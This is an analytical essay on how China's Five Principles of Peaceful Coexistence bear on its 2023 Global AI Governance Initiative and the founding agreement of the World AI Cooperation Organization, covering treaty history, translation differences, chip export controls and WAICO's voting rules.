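# The Five Principles of Peaceful Coexistence in China's Approach to Global AI Governance

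## Where the Five Principles come from and what they require

The Five Principles of Peaceful Coexistence, which Indians call Panchsheel, are rules of conduct between states. China and India first wrote them into a treaty in April 1954, and Chinese leaders still describe them as the basis of the country's foreign policy. The principles centre on sovereignty, a state's authority to make and enforce law in its own territory without being subject to another state. Sovereignty is closely tied to non-interference, the duty of states to stay out of one another's internal affairs.

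Chinese diplomats have since applied these ideas to the politics of artificial intelligence, beginning with the Global AI Governance Initiative that President Xi Jinping announced in October 2023 (the 2023 Initiative). They prefer sovereignty-based rules, which bind a state only if it consents and let each state choose its own domestic AI law. The alternative is universal rules, which set the same substantive standard, such as human rights or a safety limit, for how every state governs AI at home. How much sovereignty-based rules can achieve depends in part on what the Five Principles require of governments and how the principles have fared since 1954.

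### The 1954 agreement

The principles came out of a negotiation about Tibet. At independence, India inherited privileges there that Britain had extracted from the Qing dynasty, and the Communist government in Beijing wanted to end them. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Initiation of the Five Principles of Peaceful Co-Existence*, China insisted on revoking the privileges but would keep customary dealings that did not compromise its sovereignty. When talks opened in Beijing on 31 December 1953, Zhou Enlai, China's premier and foreign minister, received the Indian delegation and proposed all five principles.

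The Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs, or CPIFA, quotes Zhou as saying that the new government had already settled on the five principles for its relations with India. The Indian delegation accepted them as the guide for the talks. Some of the content predated the talks. The Common Programme, the provisional charter that the Communists and their allies adopted in September 1949, offered diplomatic relations on the basis of equality, mutual benefit and respect for territorial integrity and sovereignty.

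On 29 April 1954 China and India signed an agreement on trade and intercourse between the "Tibet Region of China" and India. Its six articles cover practical matters. Each side could open three trade agencies in the other's territory. Pilgrims could keep visiting Mount Kailas and Banaras, and porters and mule drivers could cross the border with a local certificate instead of a passport. Article 6 set the agreement's term at eight years.

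The Five Principles appear in the agreement's preamble. A preamble helps lawyers interpret the articles of a treaty but does not normally create obligations of its own. The agreement does not define the principles or provide a procedure for complaints that one side has broken them. Two months later, Zhou visited India and Burma, and in joint statements on 28 and 29 June the prime ministers proposed the principles as norms for international relations in general.

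### What each principle asks of a state

The English wording below comes from "The World and Japan" Database's *Agreement Between the People's Republic of China and the Republic of India* (1954).

1. "Mutual respect for each other's territorial integrity and sovereignty." Each state accepts the other's authority to govern its own territory, and does not try to seize or break off part of it.
2. "Mutual non-aggression." Neither state attacks the other.
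3. "Mutual non-interference in each other's internal affairs." Each leaves the other's political and legal choices alone. Much depends on what counts as interference. On a narrow reading the duty rules out coercion, such as arming rebels or threatening a government until it changes a law. On a broad reading it also rules out public criticism.
4. "Equality and mutual benefit." Large and small states have the same legal standing, and their dealings should serve both. The trade agencies are a small example: three on each side, with identical status and privileges.
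5. "Peaceful co-existence." States with opposed political systems deal with one another and settle their quarrels without war. This adds little to the other four as a duty. It describes the condition they should produce.

The original Chinese text of the first principle, reproduced in the Wilson Center's *Agreement between the Republic of India and the People's Republic of China* (1954), called for respect for "territorial sovereignty" (*lingtu zhuquan*) and did not mention territorial integrity separately. Zhou and his ministry changed the phrase to "sovereignty and territorial integrity" in 1955. *Five Principles of Peaceful Coexistence*, Alex Colville's entry in the China Media Project's dictionary of official Chinese terms, quotes a foreign ministry think tank's explanation that readers might have taken the older phrase to cover only land "under the actual control of the Chinese government".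 That would have excluded Taiwan and, at the time, Hong Kong and Macau. The new wording allowed China to invoke the principle also for territory it claimed but did not control.

All five principles are duties that states owe one another, and none concerns how a state treats its own people. A government that censors newspapers or jails critics at home breaks none of them, and the person in jail has no claim under them. The principles do not endorse such treatment, but leave the matter to each state. A state can still accept human rights duties in another treaty, since consenting to an obligation is a use of its sovereignty.

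### What the principles add to the UN Charter

In 1954 the People's Republic was outside the United Nations, where the government in Taipei held China's seat until 1971. But much of what Zhou proposed was already law for UN members. Article 2 of the UN Charter bases the organisation on the "sovereign equality of all its Members", requires them to settle disputes peacefully, and forbids the threat or use of force against any state's territorial integrity or political independence. The Charter is stricter than the Five Principles on force, because it covers threats as well as attacks.

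The two texts differ more on internal affairs. Article 2(7) bars the United Nations from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state", but still allows the Security Council to take enforcement measures under Chapter VII of the Charter, which deals with threats to peace. The third of the Five Principles places the duty on states themselves and has no exception. International lawyers also derive a duty of non-intervention between states from sovereign equality, so Zhou's version changed the emphasis more than the law. The promise of mutual benefit has no counterpart in Article 2.

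Article 1 of the Charter also lists purposes of the United Nations that the Five Principles omit, including the self-determination of peoples, collective measures against aggression, and "respect for human rights and for fundamental freedoms for all". A government can sincerely accept both documents. But Chinese officials often cite the Five Principles as a summary of the Charter, which leaves out the human rights clause that gives outsiders a reason to care what happens inside a state.

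### Bandung, the constitution and the 70th anniversary

In April 1955, delegates from 29 Asian and African countries, most of them newly independent, met at Bandung in Indonesia and agreed on ten principles. These included the substance of the Five Principles, including non-interference, but the first was respect for fundamental human rights and for the purposes and principles of the UN Charter. The governments at Bandung, including China's, evidently saw no contradiction in endorsing both human rights and non-interference, though they did not say which should take priority when the two conflict.

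The principles took longer to enter China's constitution than their present status would suggest. The first constitution, the National People's Congress' *中華人民共和國憲法（1954年）* (1954), dates from September of that year, five months after the agreement with India. Its preamble bases diplomatic relations on equality, mutual benefit, and respect for sovereignty and territorial integrity, but omits non-aggression, non-interference and peaceful coexistence.

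All five principles appear in China's 1975 constitution, whose English text is in a *Special Supplement* (1975) published that March. It applied them to "countries having different social systems" and promised socialist countries and oppressed nations China's unity and support instead. This was narrower than Beijing's position in November 1956, when it declared, after the upheavals in Poland and Hungary, that socialist states above all should observe the principles among themselves. Colville credits Deng Xiaoping with writing the principles into the constitution in 1978, but they were already in the 1975 text. The 1978 version, reproduced in the USC US-China Institute's *1978 Constitution of the People's Republic of China* (1978), extended them to relations with other countries generally. The 1982 constitution, which is still in force and which the institute also reproduces, kept all five.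 The legislature retained them when it amended the constitution in 2018 and added Xi's phrase "a community with a shared future for humanity", as China Daily's *Amendment to the Constitution of the People's Republic of China* (2018) records.

Xi spoke at a conference in Beijing on 28 June 2024, the 70th anniversary of the joint statement with India. His speech, *Carrying Forward the Five Principles of Peaceful Coexistence* (Xi, 2024), presented the shared future as the way to "sustain, promote and upgrade" the Five Principles. He placed sovereign equality at their centre, called non-interference a "golden rule", and described the five together as "universally applicable basic norms". He cited the UN General Assembly's 1970 declaration on principles of international law as proof of their reach. The declaration affirms sovereign equality and non-intervention but does not mention the Five Principles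 by name.

The 2024 speech also changed the account of who wrote the principles, crediting "the Chinese leadership" with stating them in full. Ten years earlier, as Colville notes, Xi had said that China, India and Myanmar advocated them jointly. The newer account has some Indian support, since an Indian interpreter at the original talks wrote in 2004 that Zhou had arrived with the complete list.

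Xi's speech does not mention AI, the internet or cyberspace, and it refers to technology only in passing. Xi listed "technological advancement" among humanity's aspirations, called for exchanges in "education, science, technology and culture", and invited developing countries to join a trade framework for the digital economy. His one pointed remark attacked "small yard with high fences", the phrase American officials used for tight export controls on a few sensitive technologies, including advanced chips.

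The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Beijing Declaration Of the Conference Marking the 70th Anniversary* (2024), which China drew up as host to summarise the participants' views, does mention AI once. It lists AI with climate change as a global challenge that countries must address "through open cooperation". Xi had announced the 2023 Initiative eight months earlier. If the Chinese government regarded its AI policy as an application of the Five Principles, the conference was the natural occasion to say so, but Xi did not.

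### The war of 1962 and the question of Tibet

Days after the agreement was signed in 1954, India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, said in a broadcast from Colombo that if all countries recognised these principles there would hardly be any conflict, and certainly no war. The agreement expired in June 1962. Tension was rising along the frontier and neither government wanted to extend it. By October, India and China were at war.

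Critics say the plainest evidence against the principles is that they failed to restrain even the two governments that first signed them. The text of the agreement helps explain why. It names six mountain passes that traders and pilgrims could use, but it does not draw a border, and the two governments disagreed about large areas at both ends of the Himalayas. A promise to respect each other's territory is of little use when both parties claim the same land, because each can send in soldiers and sincerely believe it is defending its own territory.

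Critics also object to how the agreement treated the Tibetans. By signing a text that referred to the "Tibet Region of China", India accepted Beijing's claim to Tibet, and no Tibetan government took part. According to a book excerpt in Indian Defence Review's *The Panchsheel Agreement* (2015), the Tibetans were "not even informed about the Agreement". The Indian politician Acharya Kripalani said in 1958 that Panchsheel was "born in sin" for this reason. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes the same events as the end of colonial privileges that Britain had obtained through unequal treaties. Both accounts have some merit, and the principles cannot settle the disagreement because they protect states without defining who qualifies as one.

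Defenders can reply that a breached norm may still be a norm. In Nicaragua's case against the United States in 1986, the International Court of Justice similarly reasoned that a state confirms a rule when it breaks it but defends itself by appealing to an exception within that rule. China appeals to such an exception by officially calling its 1962 war with India a "counterattack in self-defence". The two governments also later reaffirmed the principles in a joint communiqué of 1988 and a border agreement of 1993.

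The reply shows that governments kept treating the principles as a standard, but not that the standard changed what they did. The best evidence that it did comes from the UN Security Council. The political scientist Dawn Murphy found that all of China's vetoes between 1991 and 2020, and the vast majority of its abstentions, were on matters related to territorial integrity, mainly sanctions and the jurisdiction of the International Criminal Court. But a government that feared outside scrutiny of its own conduct in Tibet or Xinjiang might have voted the same way without any principle. Colville observes that Chinese officials reliably invoke non-interference when foreigners criticise the country's human rights record. So in practice they use the broad reading of the third principle, under which criticism alone can be a breach.

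### From territory to the internet

Chinese officials applied sovereignty to the internet well before they wrote about AI. In a June 2010 white paper, the State Council's information office declared that the internet within Chinese territory falls under Chinese sovereignty and that other countries should respect this. Xi extended the claim to all countries in December 2015, at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. He argued that the sovereign equality in the UN Charter also applies to cyberspace, so each country may choose its own way of regulating the internet and no country should interfere in another's choice. China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since June 2017, lists protecting "cyberspace sovereignty" among its purposes.

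The claim is strongest for hardware. Cables, servers and the offices of internet companies are in some state's territory, and few governments would dispute that state's right to license or inspect them. The claim is harder to apply to the information that cables carry. When a company in one country publishes something that people read in another, both states can assert a territorial right to regulate it, and respect for sovereignty does not determine whose law prevails. The same difficulty arises when a company trains an AI model in one country and offers it to users in a hundred others.

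## How the Five Principles appear in China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative

Xi announced the 2023 Initiative on 18 October 2023 at a Beijing forum on the Belt and Road, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad. The English text, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs as *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), makes eleven proposals in about two pages. It never names the Five Principles, so any link to them must be inferred from its wording. The Initiative is not binding, even on China, but it remains the country's official position, since China (2025) submitted it again to a UN commission on science and technology in November 2025.

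The 1954 Five Principles of Peaceful Coexistence are different from the "five principles for AI governance" that China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, presented to the Security Council in July 2023 (China Daily, 2023). Zhang's principles dealt with matters such as ethics, safety and peaceful use.

### The principles one by one

Of the Five Principles, sovereignty has the closest match in the Initiative, which calls on suppliers of AI products and services to respect the sovereignty of the countries they serve and "strictly abide by their laws". A model offered in many countries would therefore have to follow the law of each user's country. Chinese rules in force since August 2023 require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", so an American company that followed the proposal would have to censor its model in China. It would also have to follow French privacy law in France. The Initiative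 gives no guidance on conflicts between countries' laws.

China applies the principle of non-interference to AI by opposing its use to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or intervene in other countries' "internal affairs, social systems and social order". The 1954 agreement mentions only internal affairs, so the longer list widens the duty. Its scope depends heavily on what counts as manipulation. Few governments would defend a faked recording of a candidate on the eve of an election, but a government could also accuse a foreign chatbot of manipulation for accurately describing a massacre that the government has censored.

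Disputed territory also complicates the principle of non-interference here. Microsoft reported in April 2024 that a group it tied to Beijing had spread AI-generated material to influence Taiwan's presidential election that January. The Chinese government regards Taiwan as its own territory, so on its reading such a campaign would not interfere in another state's affairs.

The equality proposal comes closest to quoting the Five Principles. It calls for "mutual respect, equality, and mutual benefit" in AI development, and gives all countries equal rights to develop and use AI "regardless of their size, strength, or social system". The drafters evidently saw that a country without chips, electricity or engineers can do little with such rights, because they also called for shared knowledge, open-source models and help for developing countries. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step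 up global cooperation on AI* (2026) describes a July 2026 action plan that includes measures on access to computing power and on open-source development.

Help of this kind can create dependence. Colville warns that what China calls mutual benefit can mean schemes that give it disproportionate power over smaller partners. A ministry that runs its services on Chinese models and data centres might become dependent in this way, though it could just as easily become dependent on American suppliers.

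Peaceful coexistence appears in two of the initiative's proposals. One calls for international consensus "with full respect for differences in policies and practices among countries". The other opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI". The objection to exclusive groups goes further than the 1954 principle, which does not stop states from choosing their partners.

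### Military AI

Of the five principles, non-aggression has the weakest match in the 2023 Initiative, which only calls on all countries, "especially major countries", to take a "prudent and responsible attitude" to military AI. It does not mention attacks, autonomous weapons or the use of AI in nuclear command.

A June 2026 white paper from China's State Council Information Office, *More Just and Equitable Global Governance*, goes a little further than the Initiative. It calls for weapon systems to remain under human control at all times and for states to prevent an AI arms race. Neither document commits China to a limit that another government could check.

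China has not consistently supported the statements issued at the summits on responsible military AI, a series that the Netherlands and South Korea started. At The Hague in February 2023, it joined the United States and dozens of other countries in a general call to action. In Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries endorsed a more detailed blueprint, which included human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but China attended without endorsing it. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration. China and the United States did not sign.

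*人工智能全球安全治理的发展态势与新动向* (Zhu and Su, 2023), a Tsinghua University report that comments on the Hague summit, argues that the United States and Europe use "soft rules" to build their own advantage. This suspicion may have influenced the later refusals, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because China joined the call at The Hague. The refusals do not breach the principle of non-aggression, because a state can build any weapon and still observe that principle as long as it attacks nobody.

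### Differences between the Chinese and English texts

The Chinese version, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *全球人工智能治理倡议*, differs from the English in a few phrases that matter.

| Subject | English text | Chinese text, translated literally |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers' duties abroad | Respect sovereignty and obey local law | The same, and "accept the other country's legal jurisdiction" |
| Manipulation and interference | Opposes using "AI technologies" for these | Opposes using an "advantage in AI technology" for these |
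| Other countries' AI development | Opposes groups formed to "obstruct" it | Opposes "maliciously" obstructing it |
| The AI supply chain | Opposes "disrupting" it | Opposes "maliciously" cutting it off |

A UN translator cannot have caused these differences, because both versions are China's own. Zhang (2023) sent the Initiative to the UN secretary-general in *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, and the resulting document gives English as its original language.

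The added duty to accept jurisdiction goes beyond obeying the law, because a company can obey a country's laws voluntarily and still deny that the country's regulators have any power over it. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek told Italy's data protection authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data. DeepSeek's answer was hard to reconcile with the Initiative's English text and contradicted the Chinese text, but Italian officials could do nothing with the Initiative except cite it.

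The word "advantage" in the Chinese text directs the criticism at the countries that lead in AI, above all the United States in 2023, whereas the English prohibition applies equally to everyone. "Maliciously" makes the Chinese text narrower than the English on obstruction, since it condemns obstruction only when the motive is bad.

In Chinese, the equality proposal uses the four characters *pingdeng huli*, "equality and mutual benefit", which are also the fourth principle's name in current official usage. This shared wording is the best textual evidence for a link, but it is not conclusive, because Chinese governments had promised equality and mutual benefit since 1949, before the Five Principles existed as a set.

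### Proposals that apply inside every country

Several of the Initiative's proposals have no counterpart in the Five Principles because they concern how states and developers behave at home. The Initiative calls for AI to conform to "humanity's common values of peace, development, equity, justice, democracy, and freedom". It also calls on developers to avoid discrimination by ethnicity, belief, nationality or gender, and on governments to protect privacy and test AI systems according to their level of risk. These proposals would be universal rules if states made them binding.

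The Initiative's most demanding provision calls on developers to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". It makes no exception for a country's size or social system and, as written, applies equally to a laboratory in Shanghai and one in California. A government that took it literally would have to stop its own companies from building a system they could not control. However, the text does not define control or specify who would judge whether a developer had lost it.

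The common values are even more loosely defined. Each government can decide what it means by democracy, and the Chinese government applies the word to its own system. The opening proposal also refers to respecting *renlei quanyi*, the "rights and interests of humanity", rather than *renquan*, the ordinary Chinese term for human rights that a human rights treaty would use.

The text ends with China's support for "discussions" about creating a UN institution to govern AI. China also wants international decisions on AI to rest on consensus. If consensus means that nobody objects, this would protect sovereignty, because any state could block a rule it disliked. So although the proposals are universal in content, none would bind a state without its consent.

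### The argument over export controls

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department stopped companies from selling the most advanced AI chips, and much of the equipment for making them, to China without a licence. It tightened the rules on 17 October 2023, the day before Xi announced the 2023 Initiative. The equality proposal is plainly aimed at the United States, though it does not name it. If every country has an equal right to develop AI, China can present the controls as a denial of that right. The text also opposes "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. The 2026 white paper from China's State Council Information Office more bluntly accuses some countries of having "overstretched the concept of national security" to hold back others' technology.

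American officials defend the controls on security grounds. The advanced chips that train a chatbot can also help to simulate nuclear explosions, guide autonomous weapons, break codes or run mass surveillance. The Chinese government's policy of "military-civil fusion" moves civilian technology into the armed forces, so chips sold to a private company may end up with the army. Once a chip has left the country, the seller has little means of finding out whether this has happened. On this view, licensing is the United States' last chance to prevent its own technology from strengthening a military rival.

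The risk is real, but it does not justify every restriction. Controls on general-purpose chips also keep them from hospitals and universities, and give China a strong reason to build its own industry. Washington also weakened its case in December 2025, when President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. A fee does not reduce any danger the chip poses in Chinese hands. Defenders can answer that the H200 was no longer Nvidia's best product.

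Whether the Five Principles forbid a state to refuse a sale is separate from whether the refusal is wise. The principle of sovereignty favours the seller, because states ordinarily decide what may leave their territory. Refusing a sale is also not an attack, and it leaves China free to make its own laws.

Non-interference gives China a stronger argument against the chip controls. The UN's 1970 declaration on principles of international law, which Xi cited in his anniversary speech, forbids economic measures that coerce a state into giving up the exercise of its sovereign rights. But coercion usually involves a demand, whereas the chip controls mainly withhold a capability, and China cannot have them lifted by changing a particular law. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice declined to treat even a general American trade embargo as a breach of the customary rule against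 intervention. It added that a state need not continue trading with another unless a treaty or another specific obligation requires it.

Of the five principles, China invokes equality and mutual benefit, which describes how states should treat each other when they deal. Reading it as a duty to deal is a stretch. The 1954 agreement regulated trade by consent and for a fixed term, and the principles in its preamble did not oblige either government to renew it when the term ended. Beijing Review (2014), a Chinese state magazine, conceded on the 60th anniversary that the principles "lack legal weight". China has a better legal argument under trade law. In December 2022 it filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization, whose rules restrict export bans but make an exception for essential security interests.

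Chinese policy also accepts that states may refuse some sales. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Global Security Initiative Concept Paper* (2023), which sets out Xi's proposals on international security, supports "non-proliferation export control" while condemning the abuse of unilateral sanctions. The ministry's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) calls for removing technology barriers, but for the open flow of only "non-sensitive" technology resources. Since August 2023, Chinese exporters have also needed licences to sell gallium and germanium, two metals used in chipmaking, a rule Beijing justified on national security grounds. So the two governments disagree about which technologies are sensitive enough to withhold. The word "maliciously" in the Chinese text leaves room for this disagreement, since a control that a government adopts out of genuine fear is arguably not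 malicious.

The complaint is stronger where American rules apply to companies in third countries. Washington claims authority over some chips made abroad with American tools or designs, and can forbid a foreign factory to sell them to China. The factory's government can reasonably say that this intrudes on its sovereignty. Beijing weakened its standing to object in October 2025, when it announced similar rules for foreign goods containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths, though it suspended them the following month.

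### How often officials and scholars make the link

Official statements rarely link the Five Principles explicitly to AI. On the day of the announcement, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) tied the Initiative to Xi's "community with a shared future" and his global initiatives on development, security and civilisation. The spokesperson's summary of the Initiative's core components included the equality proposal but omitted respect for other countries' sovereignty and the ban on using AI to interfere in their internal affairs.

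The other official documents follow the same pattern. The security concept paper from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls sovereign equality and non-interference the most fundamental norms of international relations. AI appears much later, as the fifteenth of twenty priorities for cooperation, and the paper does not apply those norms to it. Neither its commitments nor its priorities name the Five Principles. The 2025 Action Plan calls twice for respect for national sovereignty but mentions neither the Five Principles nor military AI.

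The Five Principles appear twice in the June 2026 white paper, but never in connection with AI. China's State Council Information Office mentions them once when reporting the anniversary conference and once in a list of older Chinese ideas that includes Mao Zedong's Three Worlds theory. When discussing rules for new fields, the office asks for "peace, sovereignty, inclusiveness, and joint governance" in cyberspace, outer space, the deep seas and the polar regions. In the next sentence, it asks that AI governance follow "openness, shared outcomes, and equal rights", a list that omits sovereignty.

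The nearest thing to an official link between the Five Principles and AI is the single mention of AI in the 2024 anniversary declaration. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs put it in a paragraph that begins by saying that promoting the Five Principles helps uphold fairness and multilateralism, but the ministry did not derive any rule for AI from them.

Shared phrases are more common than explicit links. The 2023 Initiative ends with a call for equal rights, equal opportunities and equal rules in AI. In *弘扬和平共处五项原则 携手构建人类命运共同体*, the Chinese text of his anniversary speech, Xi (2024) used the same three Chinese terms for what the Five Principles promote. But the security concept paper had used nearly the same formula in February 2023, and the 2026 white paper uses it again. It is a stock phrase of Chinese diplomacy, so it is poor evidence that the Initiative was written with the Five Principles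 in mind.

Officials may prefer Xi's own slogans, such as the "shared future" and the global initiatives, to the Five Principles, which are associated with Zhou Enlai. A ministry presenting a new policy of Xi's has good reason to credit him.

Chinese scholars come closer to making the connection, mostly by inference. In *Historical Experience, Contemporary Value, and Key Objectives of the Five Principles*, Liu (2025) of the Communist Party's Central Party School writes that the principles mean "refraining from drawing ideological lines", nearly the same words as the 2023 Initiative. Liu cites a 2022 study by Zhu and Chen that applies the principles to cyberspace, but Liu does not discuss AI. Zhang Dongdong (2024) discusses AI at length in *三大全球倡议与人工智能全球治理的新理路*, and follows the ministry in basing AI governance on the three global initiatives.

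*为全球人工智能治理提供中国方案* (Lang, Li, Lu and colleagues, 2024) is a collection of short essays on the Initiative. In it, Lang Ping, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, writes that each country's AI policy falls within its own sovereign jurisdiction. Lang then writes that effective global governance requires countries to bring their policies together into a unified standard, but does not explain what should happen when a country refuses to adopt it.

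## How sovereignty is written into the World AI Cooperation Organization

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is an intergovernmental body that grew out of the 2023 Initiative. Digital Policy Alert's *Agreement on Establishment of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* dates the proposal to 26 July 2025, when China's premier, Li Qiang, announced it in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement there on 16 July 2026, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed on 31 July. By the end of August, 38 countries had signed.

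The agreement needs three ratifications to enter into force. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress approved China's ratification on 6 November 2026. Three days later, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said that China was the first country to ratify and that work to get the organisation running was continuing. The agreement then still needed two more ratifications. The ministry already calls all 38 states "founding members", but they are only signatories until the agreement enters into force.

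### What the agreement takes from the Five Principles

Of the Five Principles, respect for sovereignty appears most clearly in the agreement. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, a briefing from a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, describes WAICO as upholding the purposes and principles of the UN Charter and respecting national sovereignty and "civilizational diversity". The foreign ministry's summary adds "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits", which is close to mutual benefit. Equality appears in a report by the state broadcaster CCTV, which quotes unnamed "relevant parties" saying that members will uphold sovereign equality and mutual respect.

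None of these three accounts mentions non-aggression, non-interference or peaceful coexistence. The Charter's ban on force covers non-aggression, but its clause on internal affairs restrains the United Nations, not a new organisation in Shanghai. The omission of non-interference is a little surprising, because the 2023 Initiative opposed using AI to intervene in other countries' affairs. One possible reason is that governments cannot coordinate their AI rules without discussing how each governs AI at home, which fits badly with China's broad reading of non-interference.

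The Charter also brings in human rights, which a member could cite, for example, in a debate about police use of facial recognition. But the member would have nowhere to take a complaint, because the agreement creates only a Council of member states and a Secretariat.

The diversity of civilisations resembles the idea of peaceful coexistence between different social systems, but it is not one of the Five Principles. Xi devoted a section of his speech at the World AI Conference on 17 July to it, saying that AI should not erode "the uniqueness of cultures of different countries" (Xi, 2026). In *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Johanna Costigan, an editor at Stanford's DigiChina project, considers whether this promise would extend to Taiwan. Taiwan is building a language model on its own government data, its minority languages and traditional Chinese characters, partly to depend less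 on Chinese models. Costigan finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting the project. Xi's wording would not require Beijing to do so, because he spoke of the cultures of countries and China does not regard Taiwan as a country.

Xi does not mention sovereignty or the Five Principles in the English text of his speech, and he did not mention AI in his 2024 anniversary speech. He presented WAICO as China's answer to "the call of the Global South", meaning developing countries.

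### A civilian organisation of states

Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of public international law at the University of the Aegean in Greece, has analysed the agreement's main articles. Article 2 gives WAICO four purposes: to develop human-centred AI that is available to all, create an open and non-discriminatory environment for development, narrow the gap in access between countries, and address the risks of AI collectively. Article 3 lists its practical functions, including training, joint research, open-source work and a platform for matching countries that need AI services with suppliers.

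Article 3 also limits WAICO to civilian AI. This makes it easier for rivals to take part together, and it means an article on non-aggression would have had little to apply to. But civilian and military AI are hard to separate in practice. A model that finds flaws in software can help a hospital repair its network or help an army attack someone else's. WAICO can discuss such a model if members treat it as civilian because a private company sells it, but if they treat it as military because an army might use it, much of the most dangerous AI falls outside the organisation's work.

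Xi's speech covered danger more fully than the earlier Chinese texts. He repeated the demand that AI remain "always under human control" and called for measures to "forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, identifies this as his first known reference to loss of control specific to AI. She doubts that it shows concern about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. WAICO could take up the subject under its fourth purpose, and its Council may create subsidiary bodies. The agreement does not establish an inspectorate with the power to enter laboratories and check whether developers have kept control.

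Only states can be members of WAICO, although private companies build most advanced AI. Wolfgang Kleinwächter, an emeritus professor of internet policy, points out in DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment July to August 2026* (2026) that the nine-page treaty has no role for non-state representatives. Article 9 does allow corporations and individuals to contribute money if the Council approves and the money does not distort WAICO's purposes. An AI company could therefore donate to WAICO and supply its members without having a seat, and the Council would have to judge whether its donations gave it influence.

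Members will pay annual contributions on a scale based on that of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency that coordinates international mail. Magliveras finds the choice puzzling. The scale may appeal partly because governments joining the postal union choose their own contribution class, which suits a body founded on sovereignty.

Article 10 opens membership to all states and sets no criteria, so a government does not have to show that it has a safety regulator or a good human rights record. This fits the 2023 Initiative's promise of equality between social systems. The Council must still approve each application, and in China's view the word "states" excludes Taiwan.

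### Aligned rules and "unnecessary" constraints

One of the organization's functions under Article 3 is to "align and coordinate" members' AI strategies, governance rules and technical standards. Xi used nearly the same words the next day, when he called for alignment that would produce a "consensus-based global governance framework at an early date". CCTV, however, assured governments that joining would not affect their cooperation with third parties or bring "unnecessary constraints and restrictions" on their AI development.

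These two promises are in tension, because a country that aligns its rules with its neighbours' gives up some rules it would otherwise have chosen. The word "unnecessary" leaves open that some constraints may be necessary, and the report does not say who decides which. The promises are compatible if alignment is voluntary. For instance, members might agree on a common format for safety test results, which each could adopt when it saw an advantage. That would be a sovereignty-based rule, whereas a list of uses that every member had to ban would be a universal rule, at least among members.

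Standards can limit a government's choices without creating any legal duty. Suppose a health ministry buys a diagnostic system built to a Chinese technical standard, its hospitals store their records in the matching format, and its engineers learn the matching tools. Five years later a competitor's system may be better, but to switch, the ministry would have to convert the records and retrain the staff. The government now has fewer options, even though it made each decision freely and no one interfered in the country's affairs.

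Trade law could add a legal constraint. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers requires members, with some exceptions, to base technical regulations on relevant international standards. A WAICO standard might one day qualify, and a government that departed from it could then have to justify doing so to its trading partners. Taiwan would be an obstacle here too, because it is a WTO member and the agreement defines an international body as one open to all WTO members.

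Article 17 lets a state leave WAICO with at least a year's written notice, though it must pay the contributions it already owes. This protects a member's legal freedom well, but it would not help the health ministry, which would still be running the same system the day after its government left.

### How a member can lose a vote

Like the 2023 Initiative, Article 7 of the WAICO agreement starts from consensus, but if consensus "cannot be reached after every effort has been exhausted", the Council votes. The vote is valid only if two-thirds of all members attend, and a decision passes if two-thirds of the members "present and voting" support it.

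At least two-thirds of the 38 members must attend, which means 26. If only those 26 vote, 18 votes make a two-thirds majority, so fewer than half of the members could decide for the whole organisation.

| Members | Must attend | Votes needed if only that number vote | Votes needed if every member votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |

Magliveras's figures are slightly too low. He writes that with the 29 original signatories any 13 votes would carry a decision, but 13 of 20 is 65 percent, just under two-thirds. He also warns that with three members, the minimum for the agreement to enter into force, one vote in favour could be enough. If two members attend and both vote, both must agree. One vote is enough only if the other member abstains and the Council, like the UN General Assembly in its usual practice, does not count abstentions as votes.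 His underlying worry is still sound, because two of the three members could run the organisation.

Abstentions would also matter in a larger Council. If 26 of 38 members attended, eight abstained, and the Council followed the General Assembly's practice on abstentions, 12 votes would carry a decision. The Council can decide how to count abstentions when it adopts its rules of procedure.

Magliveras describes no veto and no extra votes for large members, so China's vote should count the same as Lesotho's. If all 38 members voted, any 13 could block a proposal, and SESEC's list of members includes 13 African states. Together they could block a proposal that China supports, even though China proposed the organisation and hosts it. But many of them borrow from China or buy its technology, which may make them reluctant to do so.

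Majority voting does not in itself violate sovereignty, because a state that ratifies the agreement consents to the voting procedure, including the possibility of losing. But it consents before it knows what the proposals will be, so this is a weaker protection than a rule under which every state must accept each new obligation separately. How much weaker depends on whether the Council's decisions bind the members who voted against them.

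### Whether the Council's decisions bind

The Council's decisions on the organisation's internal business evidently bind even the members that vote against them. The Council sets the scale of contributions, admits new members and decides which donations to accept. A member could vote against the budget and still owe its share, or oppose an applicant and still have to accept it as a fellow member.

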